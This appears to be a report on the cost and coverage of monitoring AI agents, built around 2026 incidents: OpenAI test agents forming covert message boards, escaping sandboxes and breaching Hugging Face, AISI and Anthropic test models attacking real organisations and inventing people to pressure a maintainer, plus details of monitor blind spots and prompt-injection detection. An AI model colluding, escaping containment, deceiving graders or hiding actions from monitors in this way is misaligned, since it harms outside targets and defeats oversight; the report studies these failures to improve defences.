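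In one test, only about a quarter of the messages and tool results carry the attack. The correction raised the share of attacks caught there from 7–40%, depending on the model, to 60–85%, with no false alarms. In another test, where every message advances the attack, DART caught all the attacks with an average false alarm rate of 12%. But each model was tested on only 40 harmless sessions per test. By the rule of three, zero false alarms in 40 sessions is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7.5%, and the small company in the earlier example needed 0.1%.

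Wang and colleagues ran all six models, which had 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, on one Apple M3 Ultra desktop computer. DART added between 0.14 and 0.56 seconds per step, while a full step by the agent took 3.9 seconds with one of the smallest models. Most of the added time came from processing the conversation a second time. A version that took the activations from the running model would need about 0.02 milliseconds, but the developer would have to change the software that serves the model.

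DART responds to an alarm by quoting the suspicious passage in the conversation and reminding the agent not to act on it. No reviewer has to read anything, but false alarms can still lead agents to refuse harmless tasks. On the test where DART caught every attack, agents refused 15% of harmless tasks, up from 7% without DART. They also complied with 25% of the attacks despite the reminder, down from 84% without DART.

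The reminder can make small models more vulnerable. In a further test with planted instructions, Qwen3-8B went along with one type of attack more often, rising from 33% to 87%, because it followed the instruction that the reminder quoted. The test covered only 15 sessions, but developers with little money are the most likely to use a model of this size. Removing the suspicious passage worked much better, although the agents then finished fewer of their tasks.

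Customers of a closed model can't run DART on it. Wang and colleagues mention another method, TRACES, which uses a separate model as an observer. TRACES might work for these customers, but they would have to pay for a second model to read every session.

### Failures without labelled examples

Anthropic could write down in advance what its classifiers should catch and produce as many artificial examples as it needed. Nobody can do this for an emergent failure before it happens. The low cost also depends on keeping about 94.5% of traffic out of the second stage, which checks for the same misuse as the probe. If Claude deleted a customer's files during an innocent task, neither stage would have been trained to detect it.

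Wang and colleagues come closest to testing this. They applied their method to Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of cases in which the agent itself does something unsafe, such as sharing a confidential file outside the company. On the same measure that Pramod and colleagues used, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the monitor scored between 0.65 and 0.71 on the more capable models and close to 0.5 on the weakest. On another collection of unsafe sessions without planted instructions, it scored 0.77 on one model and 0.80 on another.

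Their explanation is that an instruction from outside changes the model's internal state a lot, while an agent's own bad decision looks internally much like an ordinary one. In another experiment that supports this, they planted harmless instructions in place of harmful ones, and the monitor still flagged 98% of them. It had mostly learned to recognise planted instructions, which helps explain why it did poorly where there were none.

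More examples might help, but the monitor on Agent-SafetyBench was already trained on about 30 unsafe cases per model, and a more complex classifier did no better. Some emergent failures may leave a clearer trace than these did, but a developer can't know this about a failure it has not yet seen.

Once someone has noticed a failure, a probe can watch for it in all traffic at almost no cost, provided the developer can collect enough examples. Suppose the failure occurs once in a million sessions and the probe needs 30 examples, as DART did. A developer with 200 million sessions a month would record 30 cases in less than five days, while one with 200,000 would need more than 12 years. The smaller developer could try to recreate the failure, but only once it understood the cause.

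Someone still has to notice the failure first, which requires a monitor with a broader task than spotting one kind of misuse. OpenAI's multistage monitor for its own research has such a task, and its overhead is roughly 20%, about 25 times the 0.8% estimated for Anthropic's classifiers.

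## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach: warnings missed, then a 20 percent overhead

OpenAI announced the 20% figure on August 18, 2026, five weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to break in. They were taking a test inside OpenAI and looking for ways to cheat. Money was not the main constraint on catching the problem. OpenAI had the funds, staff and records to discover it early, and one of its security tools raised an alarm two weeks before the breach.

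### From a note in May to a breach in July

OpenAI trains and tests many of its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what a model can reach. Many of the agents in this case had no internet access and no permission to contact each other, but they could install software packages through a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent used this service on May 12 to leave a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an unauthorized message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service.

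OpenAI trains its models to work together using an official collaboration tool. It believes they carried this behaviour over to settings without it. Nobody designed or predicted the message board, so it was an emergent failure.

OpenAI's staff came across the agents' activity four times:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert still did not know about the board |
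| June 27 | A security tool detected a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the collapse of the shared service | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew of; testing resumed on July 7 |
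| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to the breach on July 20 |

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. On July 8, a day after testing resumed, the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, this time written in folder names. OpenAI had trained the main model in the breach while the first board existed, so wiping the board did not remove what the model had learned from it.

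The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI, which had been investigating the same incident, warned Hugging Face about some stolen credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

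The delay also put OpenAI at risk. From July 13 to 19, the agents attacked the company's network and gained full control of a research cluster. They could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These included credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool, so a developer that reacts slowly may also lose its monitor.

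OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it published the same day, it says only that they "could have".

### Monitoring that did not cover the test

Before the incident, OpenAI used monitors that read its models' chains of thought. They covered many of its frontier training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests involved in the incident. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, where capable models had access to sensitive systems and networks. The sandbox was supposed to keep the test agents away from both.

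The agents left warning signs that a monitor could have read. In one chain of thought that OpenAI published, an agent noted that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked access token and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI also found signs when it later searched the records of a training run behind the main model. Agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often as the run went on, and some had earned rewards for it, which can teach a model to do it again.

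OpenAI's budget can hardly have been the main obstacle to extending the monitors. Extending them would have required more computing power, which money could have bought, but OpenAI already had the monitors and the records, and it extended the coverage within weeks of the breach. More likely, it trusted the sandbox too much to check what was happening inside. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who was "not really sure" why any frontier lab would not monitor its agents' logs constantly.

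### Safeguards that were off

OpenAI's products have several protections that the test agents did not. Classifiers block dangerous requests, the system prompt contains standing instructions to stay within bounds, and auto-review uses a second model to check risky actions. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers because refusals would have kept the test from measuring how well the model could hack.

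A bigger budget would not have changed that reason, and some of the missing protections cost very little. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the models with the system prompt and supporting software from its products, and their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. But a cautious prompt might also lower a model's score on the test, so OpenAI would still have had to choose between safety and measuring the model's full ability.

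OpenAI could have avoided that choice by running auto-review in the background to raise alarms without blocking anything. When OpenAI tried auto-review on sessions from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The production classifiers would probably have been less useful for this. OpenAI found that they would have flagged the models' answers on ExploitGym as unsafe, even though writing attacks was the assigned task. Reviewers can't use an alarm that goes off in every session to identify which agent has left its sandbox. Whoever sets up a monitor for such a test has to specify what the task allows.

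OpenAI could also have found a warning in the test results. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A developer can list the unsolved tasks with almost no extra work, then more closely monitor the agents working on them or remove the tasks that no agent could solve honestly.

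### Alerts that did not stop the run

The three alerts came from conventional security and system monitoring, which picked up a network scan, a collapsed service and some odd use of credentials. None came from a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The conventional tools gave the first automatic warning two weeks before the breach, and smaller developers can buy tools of this kind too.

All three alerts came on weekends (Saturday, June 27, and Sundays, July 5 and 19). A small firm might have had nobody on duty, but OpenAI had people available each time. On June 27 they correctly concluded that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route through the network, but they did not treat this as a reason to stop.

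The response on July 5 was more forceful, but it treated the incident mainly as a software vulnerability. OpenAI closed the gap, reported it to the software's maker and restarted the tests two days later. Fixing one vulnerability does little to stop agents that are looking for any way out. If the people in charge had known what colleagues had seen in May and June, they might have asked why the agents were writing to each other at all.

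OpenAI's reviewers were looking at the right evidence, so having more of them might not have helped. They needed clear rules about when to stop a run, who had to be told and who could approve a restart. OpenAI says it is now writing such rules. The security experts at IANS give the same diagnosis in the title of *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), and add that OpenAI has left open which standards and controls the whole industry should adopt.

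When rules like these cause an unnecessary stop, they waste computing time and delay research. After the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned training run. A developer in a close race may feel it cannot spare the time, even if it has plenty of money. It is unclear whether this pressure influenced the advice on June 27.

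### The bill for the investigation

By early August, OpenAI had used AI agents to search more than 7 billion logs, and the investigation had used 3 million GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Three infrastructure experts told Forlini that this computing was worth $4 million to $15 million, depending on the chips, with about $7 million a safe guess. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its research budget instead of spending extra money. The investigation was still going on, so the final amount was probably higher.

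At an overhead of 20%, 3 million GPU hours would have been enough for live monitoring of 15 million GPU hours of agent activity. The comparison is rough, because nobody knew beforehand which tests would go wrong, so OpenAI would have had to monitor all similar work. But it suggests that leaving the tests unmonitored may not have saved any computing power.

OpenAI also let in three outside researchers: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back to answer questions about the data and then to give them a more complete set. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

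They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Much of the evidence came from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The three of them could not read all of this, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The $400,000 in credits comes to about $300 per transcript. The small company in the earlier example pays 0.3 cents, about 100,000 times less, to have Haiku 5.5 read a trace once. Its traces are far shorter, and the credits also paid for experiments, but the gap gives an idea of how much more it costs to understand a failure than to screen for one. A small developer that finds something alarming in its logs could easily spend more on one investigation than on years of routine monitoring.

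OpenAI also gave the outside researchers things they needed that are hard to buy: unredacted transcripts, unusually high usage limits and time with its staff. In return, it could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues mostly studied the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies, so the account of how staff handled the alerts comes mainly from OpenAI.

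### The new monitoring system

The system OpenAI announced in August is its cascade of activation classifiers and automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. If the alarm is serious, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false or pause the activity, so a run could continue for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

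The duty to pause addresses what went wrong on June 27, when staff saw no need to stop the test and let it run. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alarm was false to continue the test.

The August rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model had tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach. For Astra, a more capable model, the rules covered every use with tools. They would have covered the ExploitGym tests. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in all internal deployments with tools and in most other settings, including external ones, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

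OpenAI described the system again on October 29, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It now had four automated layers: the probes, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier reinforcement learning and employees' coding sessions skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. OpenAI designed the probes to catch as much as possible, even if they raise false alarms, and they presumably flagged too much of this work to be worth running.

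The reviewer checks these sessions at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. For other activity, the reviewer also reads a random 5% of what the probes let through. The small company in the earlier example could afford to run its most expensive monitor on only a random 0.5% of its traces.

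If the reviewer flags something, the investigative agent looks up the purpose of the test, reads the available transcripts and can write code to examine the evidence. This should help it tell an assigned attack from an unassigned one, which the production classifiers could not do reliably.

A developer also has to be able to stop a run quickly. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job has an identification number, which the software that runs the models checks before it produces more output. Once someone orders a job to stop, its output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all the jobs that depend on it stop as well. OpenAI needs Control Room because its research runs on many separate and frequently changing systems. A developer with one server can get much the same effect by switching it off.

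### What the 20% measures

OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored" and says it varies substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model rather than training it, so the 20% does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. Monitoring a quarter of that computing would add 5% to the total, and monitoring half would add 10%. OpenAI has not disclosed the share it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which also reports that customers will not pay for the monitoring.

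The 0.8% estimated for Anthropic's classifiers is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because those classifiers look for only one kind of misuse. OpenAI's system looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, often in long sessions, including some where the agent's assigned task is hacking. A larger share of its agents' activity is therefore likely to look suspicious and reach the expensive monitors.

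That alone cannot explain the difference. Anthropic's second stage processes about 5.5% of traffic and accounts for nearly all of the 0.8% overhead. If it processed all traffic, the overhead would still be only about 15%. So either OpenAI's monitors do much more work on the activity they examine, or they are larger relative to the models they monitor. An investigator that reads whole sessions and writes its own code would fit the first explanation. Both overhead figures come from the companies' own measurements.

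The 20% overhead figure dates from August, when OpenAI described probes that ran on every token. Sending all frontier reinforcement learning straight to the reviewer probably adds overhead, though checking once per turn limits the increase. The overhead in late 2026 could be higher or lower than 20%. Either way, the total cost of monitoring has probably risen, because OpenAI monitors more of its work.

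A 20% overhead would cost the small company in the earlier example $10,000 a month, less than a third of the $36,000 it would pay to keep one reviewer on duty around the clock.

### Whether the new system would have caught it

OpenAI claims that the system it had by late August would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* later reported that OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity through the expanded system. In the replay, an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach.

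OpenAI made this estimate itself, afterwards. While reviewing the old records, it also improved its monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, the replay partly tests it on cases it had already learned from. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not tasked with confirming its claims. An early page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the alert that OpenAI's staff received two weeks before the breach did not prevent it.

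An incident in September is a fairer test, because OpenAI could not have tuned its monitors to it. The sandbox failed again during training, when a model used an error in the network settings to reach the live internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and this time a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. This is only one case, and the details again come from OpenAI.

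The July agents were fairly easy to monitor in one respect, because they wrote openly in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the test's automated grader. But in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents at some point disguised one command as another, though only on a small scale. A monitor that read only the commands could have missed this.

Pachocki and his colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that chains of thought will become less useful to monitors as models become more capable. They studied how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write, though both are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without a chain of thought. Reinforcement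 learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. A developer could avoid some of this decline in monitorability by giving up the training methods responsible, but it relies on the same methods to make its models better.

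## Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute and outside testers: what smaller organisations caught and missed

Hugging Face contained the July breach about a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents had caused it. Hugging Face is much smaller than OpenAI, but investors valued it at $4.5 billion in 2023. When the agents broke in, it could keep staff working around the clock, bring in outside forensic specialists and run a large AI model on its own machines. Few smaller developers could do all of that. The other organisations that caught or missed misbehaving agents in 2026 range from a government institute to a few people reading the edit history of an old wiki.

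### Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through ordinary security monitoring with a language model added. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model separates real signals from daily noise in the company's security records. Several related signals revealed the intrusion.

The agents had probably been inside Hugging Face's systems for about two days, mostly over a weekend, before anyone noticed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the same document's figure of roughly two and a half days spent inside the company's systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on Thursday, July 16, and said it had detected it earlier that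 week. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed and that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud service was only a simulation. An alarm triggered only by deleted data would not have gone off. The number of failures also made the log hard to read. Hugging Face gave the log to AI agents, which rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days.

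Hugging Face first tried to use frontier models from commercial providers for this work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The July 16 disclosure does not name the models. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, a blog post drafted with Anthropic's Claude, identifies them as Claude Opus and Claude Fable and cites Hugging Face's incident report.

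Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face hasn't published the cost, but reading the log can't have been expensive. At a generous 1,000 tokens per action, one pass over 17,600 actions would cost less than $2 on Claude Haiku 5.5, and a hundred passes less than $200. It is harder for a small company to have a suitable model installed and tested before an attack, as Hugging Face now recommends. A commenter on the post claimed that four small desktop machines could run GLM-5.2 well enough for this, but nobody there tested the claim.

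AI analysis also makes mistakes. The outside researchers who studied OpenAI's side of the breach relied on it too, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The evidence may also have gaps, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox they had used. At least 20% of the agents in the outside researchers' data showed clear interest in altering their transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

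The attack was easier to recognise at Hugging Face than at OpenAI, so the comparison doesn't show that Hugging Face was simply better at monitoring. Any attack on Hugging Face's servers was unexpected, but OpenAI had told its agents to hack, so its records were full of attacks that it expected. Hugging Face also couldn't see where the attack came from, and when it published its disclosure, it still didn't know which model the attacker had used.

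### The UK AI Security Institute

Two weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, faced the same problem as OpenAI. It was running a hacking test with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and had given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused.

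On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI did not need a better sensor or more money to act faster than OpenAI, whose staff had let their test continue after a similar alert on June 27.

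The misbehaviour began on Saturday, July 25, but the alert did not come until Tuesday, and it came partly by luck. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the worst sequence lasted 34.5 hours. The agent set off the alert by using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. The same messages sent over an ordinary connection, which the test allowed, would probably not have set it off. AISI acknowledges that it had no real-time monitor on the test, and it is now building one.

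Such a monitor would have cost very little to run. NeuralTrust, a security company, says the 122 runs contained more than 212,000 messages in total, a figure that AISI's own summary does not include. At 750 tokens per message, as in the earlier example, that is about 160 million tokens. Reading them once would cost $16 on Haiku 5.5, or about $1,600 on GPT-6 Astra. The version of Haiku on sale in July was ten times as expensive, so it would have cost $160. A monitor that reread the history at every message would cost far more, because the average run had over 1,700 messages, but AISI did not need one that thorough to check whether the agent was contacting people outside the test.

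People could also have found the problem by reading a sample of the runs. Misbehaviour occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so someone who read 30 at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. But they would have found it only after the runs had finished, and the agent was writing to real people during them.

After the incident, AISI reviewed all the runs using automated scanning and expert reading. NeuralTrust describes this review as manual, but it is hard to believe that people read every message. Even at ten seconds per message, that would take one person nearly 590 hours, or about 15 weeks of work.

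Some of the misbehaviour had causes that AISI could have removed without a monitor. In several runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to require that instruction. But in other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

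Anthropic later reviewed the incident and found Mythos 5 very difficult to turn back once the attack had begun. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model persisted even after Anthropic told it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers. DART's approach of answering an alarm with a reminder may therefore not work on a model like this one, and the developer also needs a way to stop the run.

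### Anthropic's breaches and Irregular

About one run in 12 went wrong at AISI. Anthropic was looking for something much rarer when it searched its own records in late July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests run with outside contractors. Willison (2026) quotes the totals as six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. He adds that the earliest incident happened in April, so Anthropic took at least three months to find it.

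Anthropic's review also missed an incident. On September 9, the company disclosed a fourth breach, which had happened in January, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026). The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) describes the other three.

| Model | When | What it did | When Anthropic found it |
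|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | Set a wrong address for its target, which made the task impossible, then looked for another way and got into real systems | After the July review |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July | In four runs, broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached its database | July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April to July | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company | July review |
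| Internal research model | April to July | Could not reach its target, scanned about 9,000 systems on the internet and broke into a real company's application | July review |

The developer that owned the model and the contractor that ran the test both missed the breaches, and the companies that the model attacked appear to have missed them too. The State of AI reports that Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations from the July review, and that neither had noticed anything. One of the systems that ran the malicious package belonged to a security company that installs such packages to check them.

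The models left evidence that a monitor could have read. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model came across signs that the company was real, and in two of them it reasoned that the company must still be part of the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but rejected the idea, partly because the computer's clock showed 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. A developer could have used a cheap monitor to flag any run in which the model considered whether its target was real.

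Irregular, which tests new models for several frontier developers, was the contractor behind the Opus 4.7 test. *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that Irregular's engineers invented a name for the fictional company and checked whether it was in use, but missed a little-known website with the same name. The test was supposed to have no internet access, but a setup mistake left it connected. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real site.

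Irregular could have avoided the coincidence for free by using a name with a reserved ending, such as ".test" or ".example", which no real website can use. But a model might recognise such a name as a sign that it was being tested and behave differently, so the test would have been less realistic.

Irregular gives several reasons its monitoring did not catch this. Customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a test involves thousands of simulations, too many to read by hand. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Most importantly, existing monitors flag nearly everything the models do, as OpenAI's production classifiers would have done on ExploitGym.

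This is a good argument against monitors that look for attacks in general, but it doesn't apply to simpler monitors. If a test is meant to have no internet access, any outside connection is a fault, whatever the model is doing. An ordinary firewall can record those connections without AI and would raise very few false alarms. This would work less well for a test like AISI's, where agents were allowed to use the internet and many connections were legitimate.

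Irregular's mistake also affected other developers. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reports that OpenAI told its models in one test that they had no internet access. Irregular had misconfigured that environment as well, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website, treating it as part of the simulation. CyberScoop dates this to July 29, two days after Anthropic had notified its testing partner. If the dates are right, the warning did not lead to the faulty test being fixed or stopped in time. Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on July 30. Models being tested for Meta also reached the live internet, which EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) also attributes to a misconfiguration.

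Irregular ran tests for several developers, so it was better placed than any one of them to notice a recurring problem. It still learned of the problem by working with one of its customers, so pooling records does not help much unless someone searches them for the right thing.

It is also hard to find out how often this happened. Irregular treats its customers' disclosures as one underlying issue, and its August 14 account gives no total for real-world attacks. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like one, The Blaze reports. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The evaluations were never sealed* (2026) had counted seven disclosed incidents by August 6 and attributed five of them to Irregular. Irregular is mostly counting causes, while Onyx is counting breaches, which is the number a company that might be attacked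 by mistake would want to know.

A much smaller organisation could have afforded the search. If Anthropic's runs were as long as AISI's, reading all 141,006 once with Haiku 5.5 would cost about $18,000. They were probably shorter on average, which would lower the cost. A small testing firm with a hundredth as many runs would pay about $180. But Anthropic missed the January breach even though it knew roughly what to look for, so a single search cannot prove that nothing else happened.

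### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

Trajectory Labs, a testing company, had trouble containing the misbehaviour it was looking for. It was testing whether agents would respect restrictions when given an impossible task. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that the company gave 80 agents, all running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, ten non-existent problems from the FrontierMath benchmark. The agents could search the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the benchmark.

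Besides searching, the agents looked for administrator credentials, tried to break into the site's database and posed as Epoch employees. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three such events in October 2026 and says the agents did not access any private data. Epoch had already noticed the attempts when it heard from Trajectory Labs, and it agreed to let the test continue on a copy of its site.

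The copy did not keep the agents away from the real site. They worked out that it was a copy and found the real site's network address. When Trajectory Labs blocked that address, the agents found another. The company then blocked all direct connections to Epoch, but an agent fetched public pages through an outside service that reads websites for users. The agents had also set up a message board to exchange methods, as OpenAI's agents had done in May.

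Each of these repairs closed only one route. Blocking the whole internet except for what the test required would have been safer. Even that can fail if the list of permitted sites is too broad. EDRM reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, let its Kimi K3 model reach GitHub during a test, and the model found the answers there.

Every repair also needed a person who understood the test and the network well enough to see what the agents had done. A small team may have only one such person, and a better monitor won't help if nobody else can judge its alarms when that person is away. AISI's worst run lasted 34.5 hours without a break, longer than anyone can safely watch alone.

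Hiring more people is an expensive way to solve this. A small tester can instead refuse to start a run unless two people who can stop it are available, and set the system to stop automatically if nobody answers an alert. Small teams have an advantage here, because an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time and perhaps a day for a team with 80 agents, but much more for OpenAI. The rule costs almost nothing if customers accept that results may arrive late, but it is difficult for a contractor that has promised them within 48 hours.

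### Traces in public records

Some of the most useful detection in 2026 came from people with no access to the models. One group found about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's in the public edit history of a 25-year-old German wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (collusion.wiki) reports that the agents were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, and that they found a way to write anyway and used the wiki to share answers.

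The wiki's moderators had noticed too, and deleted some of the posts. They hardly needed a monitor to notice a flood of new posts, because people had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous ten years. The same posts would have been much harder to spot on a busy forum. Low traffic makes it harder for a small developer to find rare failures, but easier to see a sudden change.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues at the nonprofit Transluce searched the public records of urlquery.net, a service that scans websites for security problems, and found about 30,000 scans that may have come from AI agents (*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, 2026). The agents seem to have used the service to reach parts of the internet that were closed to them. They also tried three times to hack providers of public data, including an Australian government website. The activity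 goes back to at least March 6, two months before the earliest previously known incidents. At least some of it came from agents that others had linked to OpenAI.

Records like these are free to download, and anyone can check the findings. But the researchers depend on what the agents leave in public and how long each website keeps it. Their findings also tend to come late. Cable and colleagues published on September 23, more than six months after the first activity they could confidently date.

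Outsiders also can't read the agents' reasoning, so they often have to guess the purpose of the activity they find, and sometimes its source. On September 28, Transluce reported attempts in May and June to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives. The attempts looked like the work of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them from public records. OpenAI, which holds its agents' transcripts, told the Associated Press that it was reviewing the findings.

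## Smaller and open-weight developers: what they disclose and what they can see

Most of the failures that came to light in 2026 involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Other developers' models may misbehave less, but it may also be that nobody has looked as hard, or that someone looked and did not publish. Three industry surveys give some idea of who monitors what. Their evidence dates from before the Hugging Face breach, so the results do not reflect any changes companies have made since.

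### What the surveys cover

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to covering emergent failures. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies using 37 indicators. One indicator is whether a company has concrete plans to detect misbehaviour when its own staff use its models. The evidence came from public documents up to June 3, 2026, and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered.

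The institute found public plans or promises from four companies. OpenAI described a monitor that was already reading the full conversations of its standard internal coding agents, including the chain of thought. Anthropic promised to log all critical AI development work and have AI check the logs. Google DeepMind would add safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring only if a risk assessment showed they were needed, and Meta promised reports on the risks of internal use. The institute found no public plan from the other five companies.

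*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. A few concern monitoring, such as whether a company discloses security incidents, misuse incidents and how often it enforces its usage policy. No separate indicator covers incidents in which the model misbehaves without anyone asking it to. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41.

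| Company | Safety grade, July 2026 | Public plan for monitoring internal use | Transparency, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Middle group |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Middle group |
| Google DeepMind | C | Conditional | Middle group (as Google) |
| Meta | D+ | Risk reports | Middle group |
| Z.ai | D− | None found | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | None found | Middle group (as Alibaba) |
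| xAI | F | None found | Bottom group |
| DeepSeek | F | None found | Middle group |
| Mistral | F | None found | Bottom group |

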